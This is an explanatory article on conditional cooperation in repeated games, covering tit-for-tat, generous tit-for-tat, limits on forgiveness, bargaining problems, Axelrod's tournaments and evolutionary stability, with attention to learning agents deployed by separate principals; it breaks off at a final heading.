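# Can Conditional Cooperation Withstand Exploitation by Learning Agents in Repeated Bargaining?

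## Repeated games, conditional cooperation and what exploitation means

Conditional cooperation means cooperating with another party only as long as it cooperates too. Game theorists study it mostly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The best-known conditional rule is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in a 1984 book, and versions that sometimes cooperate after the other player cheats have also done well.

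The players in those tournaments were short programs that people wrote by hand. AI systems trained by trial and error are different because they can learn unforeseen ways to profit from a partner's forgiveness. In many of the dealings people might hand over to such systems, the two sides must also agree on how to divide what they gain, a problem the prisoner's dilemma mostly leaves out.

### One round and many

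The prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. Studies of the repeated game usually also require that 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that steady cooperation earns more points than taking turns defecting.

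In a single round, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, separates two incentives to defect. "Greed" is T − R, the extra a player gets by cheating a cooperator, and "fear" is P − S, the loss a player avoids by not being the lone cooperator. Here greed is 2 and fear is 1.

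Repetition changes the argument because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. In theory, this does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, last revised in October 2025) notes that real people do not behave like this in long games, except in the last few rounds. It also explains that the theoretical result is fragile, because a player who thinks there is some chance that the other follows tit-for-tat may have good reason to cooperate until close to the end.

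The usual way to avoid this problem is to make the number of rounds uncertain. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, so the expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. John Nash pointed out in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which players discount future payoffs at a fixed rate.

Against an opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, always cooperating earns a total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 here. When δ is 1/2, the expected length of the game is only two rounds.

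This is one case of the folk theorem, which holds that when players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is therefore only one of many equilibrium outcomes, some of them very unequal, and the theorem gives no way of choosing between them.

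### The standard strategies

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history of play. A few strategies recur throughout the literature.

- Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the other player altogether.
- Grim trigger is the unforgiving rule from the calculation above: it cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever.
- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first, then repeats the other player's last move.
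- Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) does the same, except that after a defection it cooperates anyway with a fixed probability q.
- Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. In practice it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the round before.

Several of these strategies are reactive. A reactive strategy (p, q) cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates and with probability q after the other player defects. Always-cooperate is (1, 1), always-defect is (0, 0), TFT is (1, 0) and GTFT is (1, q). The difference p − q measures reciprocity, or how much the other player's last move affects the probability of cooperating next. It is 1 for TFT, 2/3 for GTFT with q = 1/3, and 0 for the two unconditional strategies. Grim trigger is not reactive because it requires memory of more than one round, and win-stay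 lose-shift is not reactive because it also depends on the player's own last move.

Six rounds are enough to show both the strength and the weakness of tit-for-tat. C stands for cooperation and D for defection. In the second pairing, player A defects by mistake in round 3.

| Pairing | Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT against always-defect | TFT | C | D | D | D | D | D |
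| | Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| TFT against TFT, one mistake | Player A | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| | Player B | C | C | C | D | C | D |

Against a constant defector, TFT loses only the first round, then defects too. When TFT plays a copy of itself, a single mistaken defection makes the two players take turns defecting, and their average payoff per round falls from 3 to 2.5 until another error breaks the pattern. Forgiving some defections solves this problem. When two GTFT players each forgive with probability q = 1/3, there are two retaliations on average before one player forgives and cooperation resumes. Two win-stay lose-shift players recover faster, because they both defect once after the error and then both return to cooperating.

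### When there is a gain to divide

In the prisoner's dilemma, everybody can see which action is cooperative, but in negotiations this is seldom clear. Suppose two purchasing agents divide a discount worth 10 units each month. Each states a claim without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it claimed; if they add up to more, both get nothing. Claims of 5 and 5, 6 and 4, or 7 and 3 all divide the full discount. Each of these pairs is efficient, meaning that neither agent could get more without the other getting less. Each is also an equilibrium, because an agent that alone raised its claim would get nothing, and one that alone lowered its claim would get less.

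*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. The disagreement outcome is what the players receive if they fail to agree. In the monthly discount it is zero for both; in the repeated dilemma the natural candidate is mutual defection, at 1 each. The choice is not always obvious, and Clifton mentions two possibilities: the payoff a player could secure against the most hostile opponent, and an estimate of what each would earn if the agents simply learned independently. Changing the disagreement outcome can change which division counts as fair.

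Tit-for-tat has no obvious equivalent in this game. Suppose one agent first claims 5 and the other claims 6. The claims total 11, so both get nothing. If each agent then copies the other's last claim, they swap numbers, the total is still 11, and the deal fails every month from then on. Neither agent has cheated. The agent that claimed 6 may have been greedy, or its owner may have contributed more of the orders and thought 6 was a fair share. It is impossible to tell which from the claim alone.

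Clifton's general scheme for conditional cooperation has three parts. The first is a welfare function, which ranks joint outcomes, for example by the sum of the payoffs, and a pair of cooperative policies that maximizes it. The second is a test for whether the other player has departed from its cooperative policy. A player can watch the other's actions or, if those are hidden, check whether its own returns have fallen below what cooperation should yield. The third is a punishment policy to switch to if the other player has departed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can apply this scheme just by looking at the other's last move. In a negotiation, the test depends on the welfare function, so two agents with different welfare functions can each conclude that the other has stopped cooperating, even when both are cooperating by their own standards.

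The line between dilemmas and bargaining problems is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In a repeated dilemma, one player could defect every tenth round and the other could tolerate it, for average payoffs of 3.2 and 2.7. This outcome is also efficient, and patient players can sustain it. But because the dilemma is symmetric, both players would look first to payoffs of 3 each. Asymmetric games have no such point. If a unit of the discount is worth twice as much to one buyer as to the other, an equal split of units gives each buyer 5, while an equal split of value gives the first buyer about 3.3 units and the second 6.7. A reasonable person could defend either split.

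### What exploitation means

People call a strategy exploitable in at least three senses, and GTFT with q = 1/3 shows why the difference matters. Against always-defect, GTFT cooperates a third of the time after the opening round. Over those rounds, the defector averages 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or 2.33 points a round, while GTFT averages 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or 0.67. Whether the defector has exploited GTFT depends on which sense is meant.

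By the head-to-head score, the defector has exploited GTFT, beating it by 1.67 points a round. But the defector would have earned 3 points a round by cooperating, 0.67 more than it got by defecting, so an opponent that cares only about its own total has no reason to play this way. GTFT also earned less than the 1 point a round it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

Exploitability is how much more an opponent can earn by playing its best response to a strategy than by keeping to the cooperative agreement. The best response is the policy that earns the opponent the most against that strategy, which may not be always-defect. Against GTFT with q = 1/3, an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 in one round and an expected 1 in the next. Its average is 3, the same as it would get by always cooperating. No pattern does better in the long run, so the exploitability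 is zero, but 1/3 is the highest q for which this is true with these payoffs.

A policy's safety is measured by how little it loses to a hostile opponent, relative to the security value, which is the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. GTFT falls short of that value by 0.33 a round. Whether that matters depends on which opponents it meets. An opponent that maximises its own payoff will not inflict the loss, but a badly trained one might, and so might one whose owner profits from a rival's poor results.

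Cooperative robustness is how well a policy reaches efficient agreements with policies that other people built or trained. Always-defect has no exploitability and perfect safety, but it is useless by this standard. The table compares the six strategies on long-run averages, for players who expect the game to last a very long time. The last column is one simple check of robustness, in which the partner plays tit-for-tat and defects once by mistake.

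| Strategy | Most an opponent can average (3 by cooperating) | Strategy's own average against the most hostile opponent (1 guaranteed) | Strategy's average with a TFT partner after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

Win-stay lose-shift recovers from a mistake almost at once when paired with its own copy. When paired with tit-for-tat, it falls into a three-round cycle of being cheated, cheating, and mutual defection, and both players average 2. The machine-learning literature distinguishes self-play, between policies trained together, from cross-play, between policies trained separately. Good results in self-play can hide failures like this one, which can occur even between two sensible, well-known rules.

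Exploitability is also hard to define in bargaining. It compares the opponent's best response with "the cooperative agreement", but the monthly discount example has more than one possible cooperative agreement. An agent that gives way when the other claims 6 has lost one unit if the agreement was 5 and 5, but nothing if it was 6 and 4. An agent that never gives way is hard to exploit but will often end up with no deal. Stastny and colleagues argue that this tension between exploitability and robustness is fundamental.

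### Agents trained apart and deployed together

These measures matter most when separate principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf an agent acts) train their agents offline and then deploy them to interact with each other. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without explicit coordination. Clifton starts from a more cooperative version, in which the principals can simulate the interaction beforehand and bargain over which policies to deploy. In both, each principal makes the decisive choice before play begins, by choosing the policy that will determine its agent's moves.

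This fits an older suggestion by the philosopher Peter Danielson, who treated conditional strategies as designs for agents that must do well against a variety of likely opponents, rather than as intentions a player forms mid-game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such strategies are more convincing when read this way, because a player who merely intends to reciprocate may drop the intention once it no longer benefits them, whereas a program will carry on as written.

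Unlike TFT, which is written by hand, a learned policy is produced by training, which adjusts a large number of parameters. The policy maps everything the agent has observed so far to its next action, usually as probabilities over actions. Nobody sets q directly, so the policy's forgiveness depends on how it responds to a defection, which may differ between the third round and the thirtieth. Finding out how exploitable the policy is requires searching for a best response to it, for instance by training an opponent against it. If the search finds no way to exploit the policy, the search may simply have been too weak.

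An opponent may also keep learning after deployment, either by adapting to the history it observes within an encounter or by having its parameters updated between encounters. Such an opponent can learn by trial and error which defections a fixed policy leaves unpunished. This can happen without malice or a theory of the other player, provided that unpunished defections increase the opponent's reward.

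Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that AI systems are beginning to interact with one another and adapt in response, while developers still build and test them in isolation. They add that making each agent faithful to its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals want different things. For example, two perfectly obedient negotiators can still conflict if one holds out for 6 and the other for 5.

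Stastny and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that each side has a correct model of the environment and knows the other's payoffs. They acknowledge that real principals may have neither, partly because negotiators often have reason to misstate what they want. Even with this information, a principal must commit in advance to some amount of forgiveness and some view of a fair division, without knowing whether the other agent will reciprocate, probe for weakness, or hold an honest but different view of what is fair.

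## How much forgiveness a strategy can afford

A principal that commits its agent to some amount of forgiveness needs to know how much is too much. Agents need to forgive because moves sometimes go wrong. An order fails to go through, a message arrives late, or a policy that picks its actions at random picks an unlikely one. Game theorists model this by assuming that each player's intended move turns into its opposite with a small probability ε. A good strategy for such a game lets some defections pass, but an opponent can exploit this. For reactive strategies, one can calculate exactly how much forgiveness a strategy can show before an opponent gains by exploiting it.

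### What errors do to tit-for-tat

After one mistaken defection, two TFT players take turns defecting until another error happens. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by accident, both cooperate that round, and cooperation resumes. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect that round and keep copying each other's defection until one of them cooperates by accident, which returns them to taking turns.

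An error turns mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation, while an error during alternation is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half alternating. All four outcomes are therefore equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3. Making errors rarer lengthens each phase, to about 50 rounds if each player errs in 1% of rounds, but the proportions and the average stay the same.

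This assumes that accidental defections and accidental cooperations are equally likely. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a formula that also covers unequal rates. The average falls to 1.56 if accidental defections are four times as likely, and to 1 if all errors are accidental defections. These figures are probably closer to most real dealings, since it is easier to miss a delivery by accident than to make one.

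Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that even arbitrarily low noise drastically worsens tit-for-tat's performance, and that a player can repair this with some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation. With 1% errors, two generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) players with q = 1/3 average 2.97. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise also reduced people's cooperation with a partner that followed strict tit-for-tat.

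### Deriving the limit

Suppose a GTFT player forgives each defection with probability q, and there are no errors. Because GTFT responds only to the opponent's last move, the opponent needs to consider only two ways of cheating: defecting once and then cooperating again, or defecting forever. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) prove more generally that against a strategy that responds only to the opponent's last n moves, the opponent always has a deterministic best response that depends only on its own last n moves.

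An opponent that defects once gains T − R in that round. In the next round it cooperates, but GTFT cooperates only with probability q, so the opponent expects to lose (1 − q)(R − S) compared with steady cooperation. That loss comes a round later and so counts for δ times as much. After that, both players cooperate again. Defecting once does not pay if

T − R ≤ δ(1 − q)(R − S), which means q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)).

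An opponent that defects for ever earns T in the first round. In each later round it earns T with probability q and P otherwise. This does not pay if

T + δ(qT + (1 − q)P)/(1 − δ) ≤ R/(1 − δ), which means q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(T − P)).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and δ at or very near 1, defecting once sets a limit of 1/3 and defecting for ever sets a limit of 1/2. GTFT has to satisfy both, so the limit is 1/3. Defecting once is the tighter constraint whenever greed (T − R) is larger than fear (P − S), as it is here. Shorter games leave less room for forgiveness:

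| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Highest safe q |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | Very many | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.05 |

Below δ = 2/3, even tit-for-tat with no forgiveness does not deter a one-time defection. Grim trigger deters defection down to δ = 1/2 because its punishment never ends.

For δ = 1, the smaller of the two limits is the value of q that Molander recommended. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same number in 1992 by simulating evolution among 100 reactive strategies with the same payoffs. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, the strategy closest to (1, 1/3) eventually replaced all the others.

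### The knife edge at c/b

The limit is simpler in the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains a larger benefit b. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Greed and fear both equal c, so both forms of cheating give the same limit, q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain the condition in terms of reciprocity. Suppose a player cooperates in a fraction x of rounds. A partner with the reactive strategy (p, q) then cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)x of rounds. With no discounting, the player's average payoff is

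b(q + (p − q)x) − cx = bq + (b(p − q) − c)x.

Each extra unit of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by c and brings back b(p − q). Cooperation therefore benefits the player only if the partner's degree of reciprocity, p − q, exceeds c/b.

If p − q equals c/b, the term with x disappears and the player earns bq whatever it does. Game theorists call a strategy with this property an equalizer. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) shows that the same holds against opponents that remember any finite number of rounds, so a longer memory neither raises nor lowers an opponent's payoff.

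This makes the limit a poor choice for q. Suppose b is 3 and c is 1, and a GTFT player forgives with probability 2/3, the limit in a very long game. If the opponent always cooperates, both players average 2. If the opponent always defects, the opponent still averages 2, but the GTFT player averages −0.67. The opponent may cooperate, but it would earn just as much by defecting. Rewards therefore don't push a learning opponent towards either choice, and if q is slightly higher, they favour defection. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population of gradient learners (agents that adjust their strategies in the direction that most improves their payoff) with equal learning rates never returns to GTFT after a small increase in its forgiveness.

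### Setting a margin

A designer should therefore set q below the limit, but has to estimate the quantities that determine the limit. Suppose a designer expects dealings to last about 20 rounds and sets q at 0.3. If they actually last five rounds on average, the true limit is 0.17. An opponent that alternates between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, now averages 3.18 points instead of 3, with each round weighted by the chance of reaching it. The forgiving agent averages 1.96, so it loses 1.04 points per round while its opponent gains 0.18.

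Mistakes about the payoffs can matter just as much. If the temptation payoff is 5.5 and the designer assumed it was 5, the limit at δ = 0.9 is 0.07 instead of 0.26.

Errors lower the limit too, because they weaken the link between what the opponent does and how GTFT responds. If GTFT means to forgive with probability q but its moves go wrong at rate ε, its actual degree of reciprocity is (1 − 2ε)(1 − q) instead of 1 − q. In the donation game, the limit becomes

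q ≤ 1 − c/(δb(1 − 2ε)).

With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.25 if both players err 1% of the time, 0.21 at 5% and 0.15 at 10%. A reasonable rule of thumb is to subtract the error rate from the limit without errors. Wolfe and Plotkin do the same in their model, where GTFT cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b − ε.

The next table shows what a designer gives up by forgiving less. The middle columns give GTFT's long-run average score against a copy of itself under the standard payoffs. The last column shows how far its score against an always-defector falls below the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself.

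| q | With its copy, 1% errors | With its copy, 5% errors | Loss a round to always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.83 | 2.54 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.95 | 2.79 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 0.33 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first small amount of forgiveness, especially when errors are rare. Keeping forgiveness below the limit also gives the opponent a clearer reason to cooperate. At δ = 0.9, for each 0.1 below the limit, the opponent loses another 0.27 points from a single defection.

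A cautious designer would work from the least favourable plausible values. If δ could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 and the error rate could be as high as 5%, the lowest limit on q is about 0.16, so q = 0.1 is safe throughout. Compared with q = 1/3, it loses 0.06 points a round with 1% errors and 0.19 with 5% errors, much less than the loss of more than a point in the earlier example.

A correct limit on forgiveness removes an opponent's incentive to defect, but an opponent that defects anyway still takes q points a round from GTFT. The right amount of forgiveness therefore also depends on how many opponents do this. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), which studies a noisy game where players take turns, finds that forgiveness fails when exploiters dominate the population, even if cooperation is valuable.

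### Other ways to recover from errors

GTFT forgives defections at random, whether they were accidental or planned. Other strategies try to restore cooperation in a more targeted way, but each has a weakness. The table compares them in a very long game with the standard payoffs. The second column gives the total payoff that two players using the same strategy lose when one defects by mistake.

| Strategy | Points the pair loses per mistake | Loss to always-defect | Most an opponent can average (3 by cooperating) |
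|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 a round until the next error | 1 point, once | 3 |
| GTFT, q = 0.2 | 5 on average | 0.2 a round | 3 |
| Contrite TFT | 2 | 1 point, once | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 0.5 a round | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 1 point in each of the first two rounds | 4 |

Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against someone who has it, and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. A player that defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without hitting back, and both then cooperate. A persistent defector never regains good standing and benefits only in the first round.

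By the measures in the table, contrition loses less payoff than generosity and is no easier to exploit, but it requires the players to agree about what happened. Suppose A cooperates but B records a defection. B retaliates, believing the retaliation is justified. A knows that it cooperated, so it regards B's defection as unprovoked and retaliates in turn. Each continues to see its own defections as justified, so they take turns defecting, as two TFT players would. Detectors in trained policies can also mistake cooperation for defection.

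In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift, which they call Pavlov. Generosity worked well against players that had not adapted to noise, contrition worked even better against players that had, and Pavlov was not robust. In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, however, Kraines and Kraines (1993) had reported that a family of Pavlov-like strategies reached mutual cooperation with a wide variety of opponents.

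The payoffs partly explain the trouble with Pavlov (win-stay lose-shift). An opponent that always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in turn, because Pavlov tries cooperating again after each mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, this averages exactly 3 if the game never ends, the same as cooperating. If there is any chance that the game will stop, constant defection does better, because the 5 comes first. For the donation game, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) gives the condition for Pavlov to be an equilibrium without errors as c < δ(b − c). At δ = 0.9, b must be more than about 2.1 times c, compared with 1.1 times for TFT.

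### Longer memory

A player that remembers several rounds can tell an isolated defection from a run of them. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, ignores a single mistake and stops cooperating with a persistent defector after two rounds. But an opponent that defects every other round never triggers retaliation. That opponent averages 4 points a round, and tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5.

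Glynatsi and colleagues work out how forgiving a strategy with longer memory can be without becoming exploitable. In the donation game without discounting, a strategy that remembers two rounds must cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/b after two defections. After one defection and one cooperation, its probability of cooperating, averaged over the two possible orders, can be at most 1 − c/(2b). Tit-for-two-tats always cooperates in these mixed cases, so it exceeds this limit for any b and c. For strategies that count defections over the last n rounds, the maximum probability of cooperation falls by c/(nb) with each defection.

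The total punishment for a defection is the same for any memory length n. A defection raises the opponent's payoff by c at first, then lowers it by b × c/(nb), or c/n, in each of the n rounds it stays in memory. A longer memory spreads the same penalty over more rounds. If the game may end before those rounds are played, the opponent may avoid part of the penalty, so the strategy has to react more strongly to each defection.

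For example, suppose b is twice c and δ is 0.9. A strategy that remembers one round can cooperate with probability at most 0.44 after a defection. A strategy that remembers four rounds, and lowers its probability of cooperating by the same amount for each defection, can cooperate with probability up to 0.84 after one defection but only 0.35 after four. The longer-memory strategy is more lenient toward isolated mistakes and harsher toward persistent defectors, although it takes four rounds to become that harsh.

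People also seem to consider more past rounds when moves are noisy. Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 participants play repeated donation games with δ = 7/8. In the main conditions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and players did not know when it had reversed the other player's move. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, participants cooperated in 63% to 77% of rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. The researchers estimated that 65% of participants used strategies based on more than the previous round, compared with 28% in games without errors. Tit-for-two-tats was one of the most common cooperative strategies, while few people used TFT or win-stay lose-shift. FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication of the experiment, which succeeded.

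For a player that remembers only one round, the error-adjusted formula gives a limit of 0.62 in the most favourable of these games, where b was four times c. In the least favourable one, where b was 1.5 times c, even zero forgiveness is too much, which agrees with the researchers' finding that constant defection was the only equilibrium there. The participants were thus more tolerant of a first defection than a player with one-round memory could safely be. Their opponents may have failed to exploit this because they had little time to learn. Each participant met about eleven partners for about eight rounds each, and Fudenberg and colleagues took the wide variety of strategies as a sign that learning was incomplete. An agent trained over many thousands of games would be much more likely to discover that it could defect every other round.

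## Whether conditional cooperation lasts in evolving populations

The limit on forgiveness comes from a calculation for one strategy against one opponent. In a population, strategies also spread or decline depending on what they earn, because players copy whoever is doing well or because unsuccessful players drop out. A strategy that no opponent can profitably cheat may still disappear, for reasons the two-player calculation leaves out.

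### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports Axelrod's first tournament, which had 14 programs submitted mainly by game theory experts and one that he added, which chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the highest total won. TFT, the simplest entry, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It averaged 504 points a game, where steady mutual cooperation would have earned 600.

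*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) explains that the 62 entrants to the second tournament knew these results and could design their programs around them. This time the programs had no information about which round would be the last. The rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of ending the game, but in practice Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Rapoport resubmitted TFT, which won again.

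Axelrod attributed the success of tit for tat (TFT) to four properties. It is nice (it never defects first), it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other side cooperates, and it is clear enough for opponents to understand. He also advised players not to be envious. TFT cannot outscore its opponent in any single match, and it came first overall only because its matches produced high scores for both sides.

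He then ran what he called an ecological simulation, in which a program's share of the next generation depended on its score in the current one. Programs that exploited weak opponents declined once those opponents became rare. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000), a review of later work, reports that reciprocating cooperators made up about 75% of the population after 1,000 generations, and that TFT was the most common of them.

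### How much depended on who entered

The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice, so they scored about 600 points against one another. Their ranking depended mostly on their scores against two lower-ranked entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers. TFT earned 597 points from each. Grim trigger, the economist James Friedman's entry, earned 307 from one and 207 from the other. Removing the games against those two opponents from the published score table drops TFT from first place to eighth.

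*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) used the same table to test a different tournament format. It divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners play a final. TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the time, compared with 30% for the program that had originally come second.

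The result of the second tournament holds up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries' surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won 63% of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It plays much like TFT but can break out of repeated retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so Borufsen's program might have won with different random numbers.

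Knight and colleagues also added strategies from a modern library of 209 to the original field. TFT won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy and 75% of those with four. They attribute this to the original field, whose strategies cooperated in 75% of their moves and were often designed to work well with TFT. When each move had a 1% chance of going wrong, TFT finished outside the top ten. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that TFT never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament among 176 modern strategies.

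In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore raises the same objection to the ecological simulation. He relies largely on simulations by Bruce Linster, who found that TFT ended with only a little more than a sixth of the population. When Linster varied the starting shares of the 63 programs, TFT was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. When he started instead from all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play, grim trigger usually ended with more than half the population. Forgiveness seems to have been much more useful against the programs that people happened to submit than against a systematic list of simple rules.

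In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) evolved populations of 20 strategies, each with 70 genes that fixed its move for every possible history of three rounds. The strategies played eight representative entries from the second tournament, and the successful ones produced offspring by mixing and mutating their genes. After 50 generations, most strategies resembled TFT. But in 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than TFT. It defected on the first move to see how the opponent would react, exploited the one representative that tolerated this, and settled into mutual cooperation with most of the others. No one who entered the tournament had written a program that could do this. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere, since in an ecological simulation they would eliminate the opponent they depended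 on.

### Evolutionary stability

The biologist John Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy makes the question independent of any particular list of entrants. Write E(A, B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, one of two conditions holds:

- E(A, A) > E(B, A), so a rare newcomer playing B earns less than the residents do; or
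- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B), so B does equally well while it is rare but falls behind as it spreads.

Tit-for-tat fails this test against always-cooperate. If nobody makes mistakes, both strategies earn 3 points a round against themselves and each other, so always-cooperate can become common by chance.

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that every pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, fails in a similar way if the game is likely enough to continue. When a pure strategy plays its copy, the two always follow the same path, so they never use most of their possible reactions. A newcomer can behave identically on that path and differently everywhere else. It earns exactly what the residents earn until a third strategy leaves the path, which can make the newcomer's reactions more profitable than the residents'.

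In their example, the resident is TFT, the newcomer is tit-for-two-tats, and the third strategy is suspicious tit-for-tat, which plays like TFT but defects in the first round. The table gives total payoffs when the continuation probability is 0.9.

| Strategy | Against TFT | Against tit-for-two-tats | Against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
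| Suspicious TFT | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

Suspicious players defect in the first round. Tit-for-tat (TFT) responds by defecting and gets stuck in alternating retaliation, while tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating. So if mutation keeps a few suspicious players in the population, tit-for-two-tats replaces TFT. Suspicious players then start to spread, because they earn 32 against tit-for-two-tats players, who earn 30 against one another.

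Boyd answered the proof in 1989 with *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. If players sometimes make mistakes, every history occurs occasionally, so strategies that respond differently to any history earn different amounts. After a partner's mistaken defection, a contrite tit-for-tat player defects once and earns 5, while the partner accepts the punishment and cooperates. An unconditional cooperator earns only 3 in the same position, so it can no longer spread by neutral drift.

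Errors do not help every reciprocator, though. In a very long game with 1% errors, an unconditional cooperator in a population of TFT players averages 2.96 points a round, while the TFT players average 2.25 with each other. Among GTFT players that forgive 20% of defections, it averages 2.97, while they average 2.95 with each other. Selection therefore favours the unconditional cooperators in both populations, whereas without errors they could spread only by chance. In one of the simulations that Hoffmann reviews, noise had a more reassuring effect, because it stopped populations from swinging between cooperation and defection. There, too, noise made unconditional cooperators distinguishable from the TFT players around them. Whether selection then removes them depends on which reciprocators they live among and how many defectors are present.

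### How cooperation collapses and returns

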